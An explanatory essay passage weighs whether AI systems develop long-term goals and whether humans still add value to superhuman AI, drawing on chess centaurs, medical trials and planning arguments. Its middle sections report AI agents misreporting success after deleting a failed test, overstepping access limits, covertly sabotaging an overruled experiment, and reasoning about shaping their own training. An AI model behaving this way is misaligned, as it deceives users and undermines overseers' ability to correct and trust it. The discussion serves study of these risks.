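Claim 6 matters most here, and the example given for it is an AI programmer. In training, the programmer receives a set of tests and earns a reward if its code passes them. In use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. Suppose honest code passes 80% of the time and earns one point for each pass, so ten tasks earn eight points on average. A scheming programmer could give up the first point to plant a faulty test, then pass the other nine tasks for certain and earn nine. A system that maximised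 its total would do this. But training rewards each task separately, and on the first task the scheme earns zero while honest code earns 0.8 on average, so training discourages the scheme.

Their other example is a real system, GPT-3. In training, a language model receives a penalty for each word, and the penalty is larger the less probable the model had rated that word. Suppose ordinary prose incurs an average of 4 points a word, or 400 for a hundred words. If a model wrote only "blah", the first ten words might add 100 points, but each later one would be almost certain and add perhaps 0.01, for a total of about 101 over a hundred words. A model that chose its words to minimise its total penalty would therefore write "blah" for ever. GPT-3 did not. It was trained to predict text that people had written, so making its own later words predictable never reduced its penalty.

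The argument is good, but it depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If developers reward an agent for a whole project, in which it writes the tests on the first day and the code afterwards, planting a faulty test can raise its reward for that same task. Longer training tasks therefore create more opportunities for such schemes. Claim 6 is also only that long-term goals won't emerge *reliably*. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman allowed that training on short episodes might produce such goals by accident, though they thought preventing this would be easier than giving a long-range system exactly the right goals.

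### Evolution and behaviour outside training

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means making the goals of AI systems match people's), replied that the accident might not be so easy to prevent. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people have many desires unrelated to that. Likewise, training that selects for success at short tasks might produce a system that has a long-range goal and does the tasks well because doing so serves that goal. She also thought, more speculatively, that the understanding needed to perform well in the real world might itself favour long-range goals.

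Barak asked how such a goal would arise, although he called the general question a very interesting technical one. The evolutionary example partly answers him, because it shows that selection can produce goals that differ from what it selects for. But raising children to adulthood takes many years, so evolution already favored long-range success. The example is therefore weaker evidence about whether rewards for short tasks can produce such a goal.

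Kosoy's second point, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that a long-range system could behave well in training and differently afterwards if it could tell training from real use. Its training scores would be identical to those of a harmless system, so developers could not tell from the scores which one they had.

Models can increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal measure of how often a model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the measure's threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Opus 5 in 32%. According to cheema, Anthropic has said little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

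The best available comparison with real use is evidence against the simplest version of Kosoy's worry. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or not, changed its behaviour a lot. So the models were not faking good behaviour for the tests, but they did adjust to what they thought the examiners wanted, which is the ability that a deceptive system would need.

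### Excessive zeal

When an agent does something its users never wanted, it may be pursuing their goal too hard or a different goal. A useful test is whether the behaviour would still make sense without the task.

Most of the 2026 incidents make sense only in light of the task the model was given. In September, Anthropic reported on four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found recklessness (a model kept trying to solve its exercise even when this could cause harm) and biased reasoning (it explained away evidence that the systems were real). It found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to escape oversight.

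That is reassuring about the models' goals but not about their conduct. When Anthropic replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, it did serious harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic had said in July that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and later regretted relying so much on the models' statements. The company was assessing its own product, but it had also engaged METR to investigate independently.

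Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. In at least two of these cases, Claude took access it lacked in order to finish a job, which is the kind of small-scale power-seeking that a bounded task can produce.

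IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to tell a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. The message was false and could have wasted detectives' time, but it is hard to see what lasting goal it would have served. It seems more likely that the system filled in the form because the form was there.

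Ordinary users also encounter a third kind of behaviour, in which an agent pursues the appearance of success rather than the working software the user wanted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Claim 6 gives a reason to expect this, because a convincing report of success is closely correlated with whatever earns a reward in training.

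### Goals beyond the task

Evidence of goals that users did not assign is thinner and comes mostly from experiments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic paper from November 2025 about a model trained in real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though its developers had not trained or told it to do any of this. This supports Kosoy, because training on coding tasks had effects far outside coding. It also partly supports Barak and Edelman, because the goal in the headline, maximising reward, is directly related to the training objective. But "more reward" has no natural end point, so a system that pursued it across tasks would have a reason to plan well beyond any single task.

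*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that act on their own motives against instructions, as distinct from models that simply help a user do harm. In one simulation, the model acted as an AI research agent whose managers had overruled its objection to a planned experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, in one of its 20 runs. Open interference was much more common, with several models blocking or changing the work without permission and then telling the team.

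Nobody had assigned the model the goal of stopping the experiment, so excessive zeal for a task can't explain these results. However, the simulated history already contained the agent's objections, which gave the model a motive as well as an opportunity. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for striking failures, and in 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output expressed suspicion that it was in a test. The goal was the system's own in a limited sense, but it concerned a single experiment and was not a long-range plan.

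The hardest case to classify concerns a goal that extends past the current task. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning about how its present actions might affect its future training, without being prompted to. For example, the model noted that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning.

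Barak and Edelman's programmer never looks beyond the reward for the current task, but GLM-5.3 sometimes does. It appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so this doesn't show that it has a long-range goal of its own. But Bostrom lists keeping the same goals as an intermediate goal, and the same reasoning could lead a model to behave well in training to preserve a bad goal. Even if the goal were good, a model that kept protecting it from further training after its developers changed their minds would have become self-directed.

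## Does a person still add anything to a superhuman system?

A person who reviews an AI system's work may notice that the system has drifted from its assigned goal. But review takes time, and if it also makes the results worse, few companies will keep paying for it. Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them, so it may show when a person stops improving the results.

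### Human and engine teams in chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Teams of a human and a computer came to be called "centaurs".

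"Freestyle" tournaments soon allowed any combination of people and programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first of a series of large events, beating a grandmaster and his partner in the final. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of their opponents. Glickman's *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) gives the Elo system's prediction that a player rated *d* points above an opponent will score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game on average. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should therefore score about three points in a thousand games.

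So the amateurs can't have won through their own chess skill. They used four engines, and the main job of a person in such a team was to decide which program to trust when they disagreed. Even that advantage was fragile. Ten months later, a team driven by Hydra, a chess program on special-purpose hardware, won the second event, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006).

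The best data from this period come from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. He used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, 85 were by teams. However, the teams' average error was slightly larger than the computers'. People were probably still adding a little to the computers' play.

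By 2017, human-engine teams had lost their advantage over engines alone. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best human-engine team came third. Ozymandias, a regular freestyle player, recalled in *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?* (2019) that only a couple of games among the top 20 entrants were genuinely lost. AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, and Barak and Edelman knew of no major human-engine tournament since then, presumably because the human players would be superfluous.

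These results suggest that people stopped helping between 2008 and 2017, or 11 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. Gwern gave a shorter estimate in a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), writing that teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. A reader objected that such games are a poor guide to other work because they have few options and complete information. Gwern replied that other writers had been happy to generalise from chess while the teams were winning. Chess shows that a person's contribution can disappear completely, but not how long that might take in fields where nobody agrees on what counts as winning.

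Software has since taken over the job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten chess programs with different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone.

### Correspondence chess today

Human-engine teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players may have weeks for a move and can usually consult engines. The table shows how often games in the world championship final have ended in a draw. The figures come from the American correspondence league CCLA, except the last row, which comes from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

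| Final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The only wins in the 33rd final happened because one player, a former champion, died during the event. The ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the next final, and Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) notes that all of them were draws.

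The 32nd final did have a sole winner, Jon Edwards of the United States. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he denies that the best computers simply prevailed. He says that engines are weak at long-term planning in positions with a fixed structure, so people inspired and directed the new ideas and long manoeuvres in his recent games, and computers checked them. But 200 Open Games' *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) found that only three of the event's 119 real results were decisive, excluding the games of a player who withdrew and a game resigned in a level position. Two of the three, including Edwards's own win, were decided by one-move blunders. An engine playing alone would be very unlikely to make such a blunder, so the human players seem to have affected the results mainly by making mistakes.

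Draws are an imperfect measure of what a person adds, though. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person could improve a team's moves without winning more games. Edwards may be right that his ideas were good, but they almost never changed the result against well-equipped opponents.

### A simple model of review

A little arithmetic shows how a person can go from useful to harmful without becoming any less skilled. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer with probability *a*. A reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability *f*, and repairs a wrong answer with probability *c*. Then:

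joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The table uses a reviewer who spoils 2% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Right answers that survive review | Wrong answers repaired | Joint accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 64.0% | +14.0 |
| 70% | 68.6% | 9.0% | 77.6% | +7.6 |
| 90% | 88.2% | 3.0% | 91.2% | +1.2 |
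| 99% | 97.0% | 0.3% | 97.3% | −1.7 |

As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes left to repair and more right answers to spoil. Review raises accuracy only while *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 94% for this reviewer. Getting better at finding mistakes helps little beyond that point. A reviewer who repaired every mistake but spoiled 2% of right answers would make a 99% accurate system worse. To improve such a system while repairing 30% of its mistakes, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 330.

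Reviewers can avoid much of this damage by checking only doubtful answers. Suppose a 99% accurate system flags the 2% of its answers with the lowest confidence scores, and 60% of those are right. The same reviewer would raise accuracy on the flagged answers from 60% to about 71%, and overall accuracy from 99% to 99.2%. This depends on the system giving lower scores to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

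The model also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A reviewer who makes many trivial answers wrong but catches one disastrous order may be worth having, even though average accuracy falls. And *c* will probably change as AI improves, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler and people may be unable to follow the reasons behind an answer.

### Trials of people working with AI

The best-known evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled the results of 106 experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises its finding that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the stronger partner, but when the AI was stronger, the person often lowered its performance, as the model would predict.

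*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee advanced AI, reports that human-AI teams performed worse on decision-making tasks but better when creating content. It adds that experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect, which might mean that people were getting better at working with AI or that newer systems were easier to work with.

The newer evidence gives little support to that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, screen them and extract the results. It measures differences in *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

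| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer figures draw on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original meta-analysis. If scores follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the estimate of −0.35 rests on much less evidence, and the effect varies widely between experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because each team is compared with whichever scored higher, the person or the AI, and when the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly luck.

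Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear. Many of the models studied would therefore have been old by October 2026. A stronger AI would probably change the two comparisons in opposite ways, by helping people more and leaving less for them to add.

Poor experimental design may account for some of the losses. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. Without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI. Studies that provided it had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative.

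### Doctors, students of the machine and programmers

In medicine, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues shows how much of an AI's ability can go unused. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use a language model along with their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

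The trial partly measures how well physicians could question a chatbot in 2024. The researchers wrote the prompt themselves when they tested the model alone, but the physicians only had a chatbot to consult, and some may never have asked it for a full answer. So the physicians probably didn't end up at 76% just by spoiling the model's right answers. If they had, and the scores were simple accuracy rates, they would have had to spoil at least 15% of those answers.

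The way an AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 radiology experiment in which the format of the advice had a large effect overall. Physicians who saw the model's plain answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though neither difference was statistically significant.

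Other medical trials mainly test whether AI improves the doctor's performance. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 53 participants diagnosed complex kidney cases with AI and 44 without it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted care with usual care for heart patients. These comparisons are useful to a hospital choosing equipment, but they can't show whether a doctor improves on the AI.

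*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people working with a language model did better than either did alone. The paper analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. People alone answered 55.5% correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 71% correctly alone, but people working with it did better still, improving on their own scores by an average of 24 points. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, improved people's scores by 16 points.

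GPT-4o outperformed these people by almost the same margin as the model outperformed Goh's physicians, yet the physicians gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that Riedl and Weidmann's participants discussed multiple-choice questions with the AI, which makes it easier to compare answers and notice a contradiction. With GPT-4o, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions, and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

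Riedl and Weidmann also examined a larger dataset in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and could not question it. People with the advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Most of the benefit came from accepting the advice when it happened to be right.

Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions. Judging by their messages to the AI, the people who benefited most from it were better at working out what information it had. This suggests training could help, but GPT-4o's answers left plenty of room for improvement. In the simple model, reviewing a 71% accurate system is worthwhile if the reviewer is about 2.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. For a 99% accurate system, the reviewer has to be 99 times as likely.

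In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and they took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected to finish 24% faster with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so the programs of the time needed a person, but checking and rejecting so much work took more time than the AI saved. AI doesn't always help novices either. In a laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to novices' success at a core set of biology tasks.

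METR's February 2026 follow-up suggests that AI sped developers up. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no speedup. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The two trials show how quickly AI's usefulness to developers changed, but neither measured what the AI could have done alone, so they can't show how long people will continue to add anything.

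### Choosing the problem and checking the answer

In most of these trials, the person and the AI answered the same question, a setup in which a weaker partner is most likely to be redundant. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results were better, measured against both people alone and the better partner alone, when the two handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. But it fits how people already divide planning and execution with coding agents.

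The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case of this division. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, with help from Richard Taylor. It ran to well over a hundred pages and relied on many earlier results. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer could check. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote this version in 11 days under one researcher; the 30-hour version came later.

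A proof-checking program verified all of that work, which one person could not have reviewed line by line in 11 days. A person still has to check that the formal statement, which is only a few lines long, expresses Fermat's theorem, that its definitions match the ones mathematicians use, and that the proof assumes nothing extra.

Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Suppose a puzzle involves 100 yes-or-no choices, and no method is better than trying every combination. A computer that tested a billion of the 2^100 combinations a second could need about 40 trillion years to solve it, but checking a proposed solution takes a fraction of a second. Barak and Edelman relied on this gap to argue that even a very complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier.

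A reliable test never rejects a right answer, so in the simple model *f* is zero and joint accuracy becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. This can't be lower than *a*, so this kind of review doesn't reduce accuracy, however good the AI becomes. If the test also catches every wrong answer, the AI can keep trying until an answer passes.

However, the reviewer in the Fermat project was mostly a program. Easy checking helps people keep control of AI, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do much of the work. Where no test exists, as with a merger or a war, a person checking a plan must rely mostly on judgement, and *f* may be large.

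Choosing the problem is a more secure role for people, because "accuracy" in the model means agreement with what people wanted. Somebody has to want something before the AI can be right or wrong. An agent may one day be better than most mathematicians at predicting which theorems mathematicians will find interesting, but it would still be serving their interests, and they could tell it when it guessed wrong.

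In this role, people still assign a general agent's goals, but that doesn't necessarily make them and their AI more capable. A self-directed agent could use the same proof checkers, so people would have an advantage over it only if they chose better targets or caught mistakes its own checks missed.

### Faster connections to the brain

People could also try to raise their own abilities. Elon Musk has presented his company Neuralink's brain implants partly as a way to keep up with AI by moving information between brain and computer more quickly.

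Brain implants have produced remarkable results for patients, but their published data rates are still modest. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, who is paralysed below the shoulders, could control a cursor at 8.0 bits per second, while its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. (One bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.) Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, with about one word in four wrong when using a 125,000-word vocabulary. People talk at about 160 words a minute.

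Brain-implant hardware will probably improve a great deal. In 2025 Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep, measured by decoding sounds that researchers played to the animals. Getting a person's decisions out at that rate would be much harder. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimated that people take in around a billion bits per second through their senses but think and act at only about 10. They found similar rates in typing, speaking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and argued that a brain implant would run into the same limit.

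If they are right, a faster connection would do little for a healthy adult, who can already type or speak nearly as fast as they can decide what to say. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 4,500 words a minute, almost 30 times the speed of conversation, and a company can run thousands of copies. An implant might still help if it let a computer do part of the thinking instead of only passing messages. Nobody has shown how to do that, and if someone did, we would still have to ask what the person was adding.

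### Genetic enhancement

Genetic enhancement would change the brain itself. The nearest method is embryo selection, in which parents use in vitro fertilisation and choose an embryo whose genes predict higher intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assumed that the genetic component of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain is then roughly:

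gain = *i* × 7.5 × *r*

Here *i* is how far above average the best embryo is likely to be, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the genetic prediction and the true genetic component. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. Perfect prediction would give about 11.5 points, but an *r* of 0.2 would give 2.3. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection using the genetic data then available would gain about 2.5 points.

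Repeating the selection over several generations could produce larger gains. Researchers might eventually do this in a laboratory, without waiting for anyone to grow up, by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The risks to the resulting children are unknown. Editing the genes of adults would also avoid the wait for a new generation, but nobody has shown that it can make a person more intelligent.

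Any method that begins with an embryo has a long delay that better technology can't remove. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. Todd's extrapolation puts AI close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Even if that is two decades too early, AI would reach that point when the child was about 19 and had not yet finished a doctorate.

Genetic enhancement could matter in time only if AI progress slowed sharply or governments held it back. Yudkowsky has argued for stopping the development of superhuman AI and using the delay to produce people intelligent enough to make it safe. The halt would have to last for decades, and people of ordinary intelligence would have to arrange and enforce it.

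## How far does better long-range planning pay?

People who choose goals for AI systems have to judge what will be worth having in five or ten years. If an AI could plan that far ahead much better than they can, keeping the job for themselves would put them at a disadvantage. In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argued that AI would probably gain little advantage in long-range planning, because superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans.

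### Two hypotheses about loss of control

Barak and Edelman were responding to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own could become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. They accepted that one system may eventually outperform everyone alive across many fields. But they argued that people would lose control only if two further hypotheses were true:

- **Hypothesis 1:** a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
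- **Hypothesis 2:** in several key domains, *only* AI with long-term goals will be powerful, so anyone who does without it will be at a severe disadvantage.

Barak and Edelman accepted Hypothesis 1 for the sake of argument and disputed Hypothesis 2. A hostile AI would have to overpower people who have AI of their own, so the quality of that AI matters. If short-term systems can write code, find security flaws and design machines nearly as well as a long-term system can, people will not be defenceless. Barak and Edelman imagined two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

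On their account, a task is short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits. Engineers can test the strength of a bridge design before anyone builds it, but people can't confidently judge a plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade until the company has carried it out.

They also suggested that if systems with long-term goals do prove the most capable, researchers might extract parts of them that are just as useful but have only short-term goals. For example, components of AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish.

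People can also assign an agent a long-term goal. A board could, for example, tell a general agent to maximise the company's value over ten years. So even if Hypothesis 2 is true, it gives people a reason to build long-range agents but not self-directed ones. Long-range agents would still be riskier than short-range ones, because an agent pursuing a badly chosen ten-year goal could do years of damage before anyone noticed.

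### Why forecasts fail at long range

The case against Hypothesis 2 begins with prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow until they swamp the forecast. If the error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A forecast remains useful until its error reaches some limit *L*, so:

useful range in days = *d* × log₂(*L*/*e*)

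Better measurement reduces *e*, but the range grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise add about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly 2^10. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days. Adding a year would require measurements about 10^55 times as precise.

Barak and Edelman claimed that beyond some range the best forecast is a simple baseline, such as the average temperature for the time of year, and extra intelligence can't improve on it. They did not claim that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They quoted the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to ignore questions that a rule of thumb can nearly answer and questions that even the best statistical models can't answer. Skill helps most on the questions in between. Barak and Edelman thought that decisions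 in engineering, law and medicine mostly fall in this middle range, while leaders of companies and countries have to make decisions about a much more distant future.

The formula limits prediction more than it limits control. A driver can't predict the traffic an hour ahead but can still cross a city by reacting to it. Similarly, an agent could pursue a ten-year aim with forecasts that reach only a month ahead, as long as it kept updating them. However, people with short-term AI could also keep updating their forecasts, so this doesn't show that long-range systems would have an advantage.

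### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman compared two ways of using AI to run a company. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends some of those decisions, much as Drexler proposed for strategic choices. The adviser can justify each recommendation by a measure that people understand. For example, it could recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People then make the decision.

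An AI chief executive might follow a long-term strategy that can't be justified briefly and works only if the company sticks to it. The board would have to trust the executive blindly, as a chess player has to trust an engine that recommends sacrificing the queen. Barak and Edelman thought the real world was too unpredictable for such strategies, and saw little or no evidence that they work outside games. They also doubted that a sensible board would agree to follow one. They couldn't rule out an AI executive with superhuman intuition, but they saw nothing in deep learning's successes by 2022 that suggested there would be one.

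A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one area where elaborate strategies work, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none exist. Their comparison also leaves out an AI executive that succeeds by ordinary means. It might read every customer complaint, check every project daily and correct mistakes within hours. Each decision would be easy to explain, and the board could judge the results every quarter. A human executive with enough AI assistants might do nearly as well, but would have to keep up with what the assistants found.

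### Advantages that accumulate

Kosoy argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Long-range forecasts stop depending on present conditions only in systems that stay within limits. The temperature in London can't rise indefinitely, so a forecast for a day next year is the same whatever the weather is today. Wealth and technology have no limit that people are likely to reach soon. Both have grown for a long time without levelling off, and what someone gains this year can help them gain more next year.

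Suppose two companies start at the same size and one grows 1% a month faster because it plans better. After ten years it will be 1.01^120, or about 3.3, times as large as its rival. To account for luck, the table also includes random variation in each company's monthly growth, with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

| Time | Typical size of the better planner compared with its rival | Chance that the better planner is ahead |
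|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.01 times | 56% |
| 1 year | 1.13 times | 69% |
| 3 years | 1.43 times | 80% |
| 10 years | 3.3 times | 94% |

After a month, the better planner has barely more than an even chance of being ahead. But in this model the effect of skill grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, so skill matters more as the years pass. In the weather example, skill matters less over time. The calculation assumes that the rival never copies the better planner's methods and that the market never fills up.

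Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is just noise over long periods. He added that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise. As an extreme example, suppose the right decision depends on whether an odd or even number of 20 facts are true, and a planner has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. The planner will decide correctly only about 56% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. If the decision depends on just one of those facts, the planner will be right 95% of the time. But better information would help a lot with the complicated decision. A planner with a 1% chance of being wrong about each fact would decide correctly about 83% of the time.

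Kosoy found the argument about noise suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. She replied that the world contains processes on many timescales, and the slow ones help set the conditions for the fast ones. A planner can start with the slow processes and work back to the present. For example, a company could decide where to build factories based on the age of each country's population, which changes slowly, without predicting any particular quarter's sales.

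Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for competition. A simple rule may predict the growth of a whole economy as well as any complicated one, but it can't predict which company will outgrow the rest. Kosoy, however, doesn't show that the extra 1% a month has to come from a system with long-term goals. Better purchasing, pricing and engineering produce results people can measure quickly, so short-term AI could help with them. Long-range planning matters most when a company has to accept losses now for larger gains later. Human executives already make such choices, so Hypothesis 2 depends on how much better an AI would be at them.

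### Executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman used scores from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, on a scale from 1 to 9, as evidence that intelligence matters less for long-range decisions.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the average man | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
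| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

They expected AI's main advantage over people to be fast information processing, which such tests roughly measure in humans. They argued that if this ability decided who succeeds as a leader, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. Even the heads of the largest companies score well below that level, and lower than doctors.

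*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, supports these findings with another analysis of Swedish military data. It examined about 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a large company scored higher than 83% of men on cognitive ability and higher than 92% in an interview that assessed qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

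It is harder to conclude from this that intelligence has little value at the top, because companies look for several qualities at once and few people are exceptional in all of them. Suppose that ten uncorrelated qualities matter equally, and a company hires someone three standard deviations above average on their total. That person will be, on average, only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above average on each quality. Real qualities are correlated, so the calculation is only illustrative, but 0.95 is close to the executives' actual figure. We would therefore expect executives to have moderate intelligence scores even if intelligence mattered as much as any other quality.

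Adams and colleagues also found that men with better trait scores tended to run larger companies and earn more. Both relations were nearly linear, with little sign of the diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman's argument depends on. But the relations were loose, and traits predicted even less about how executives ran their companies.

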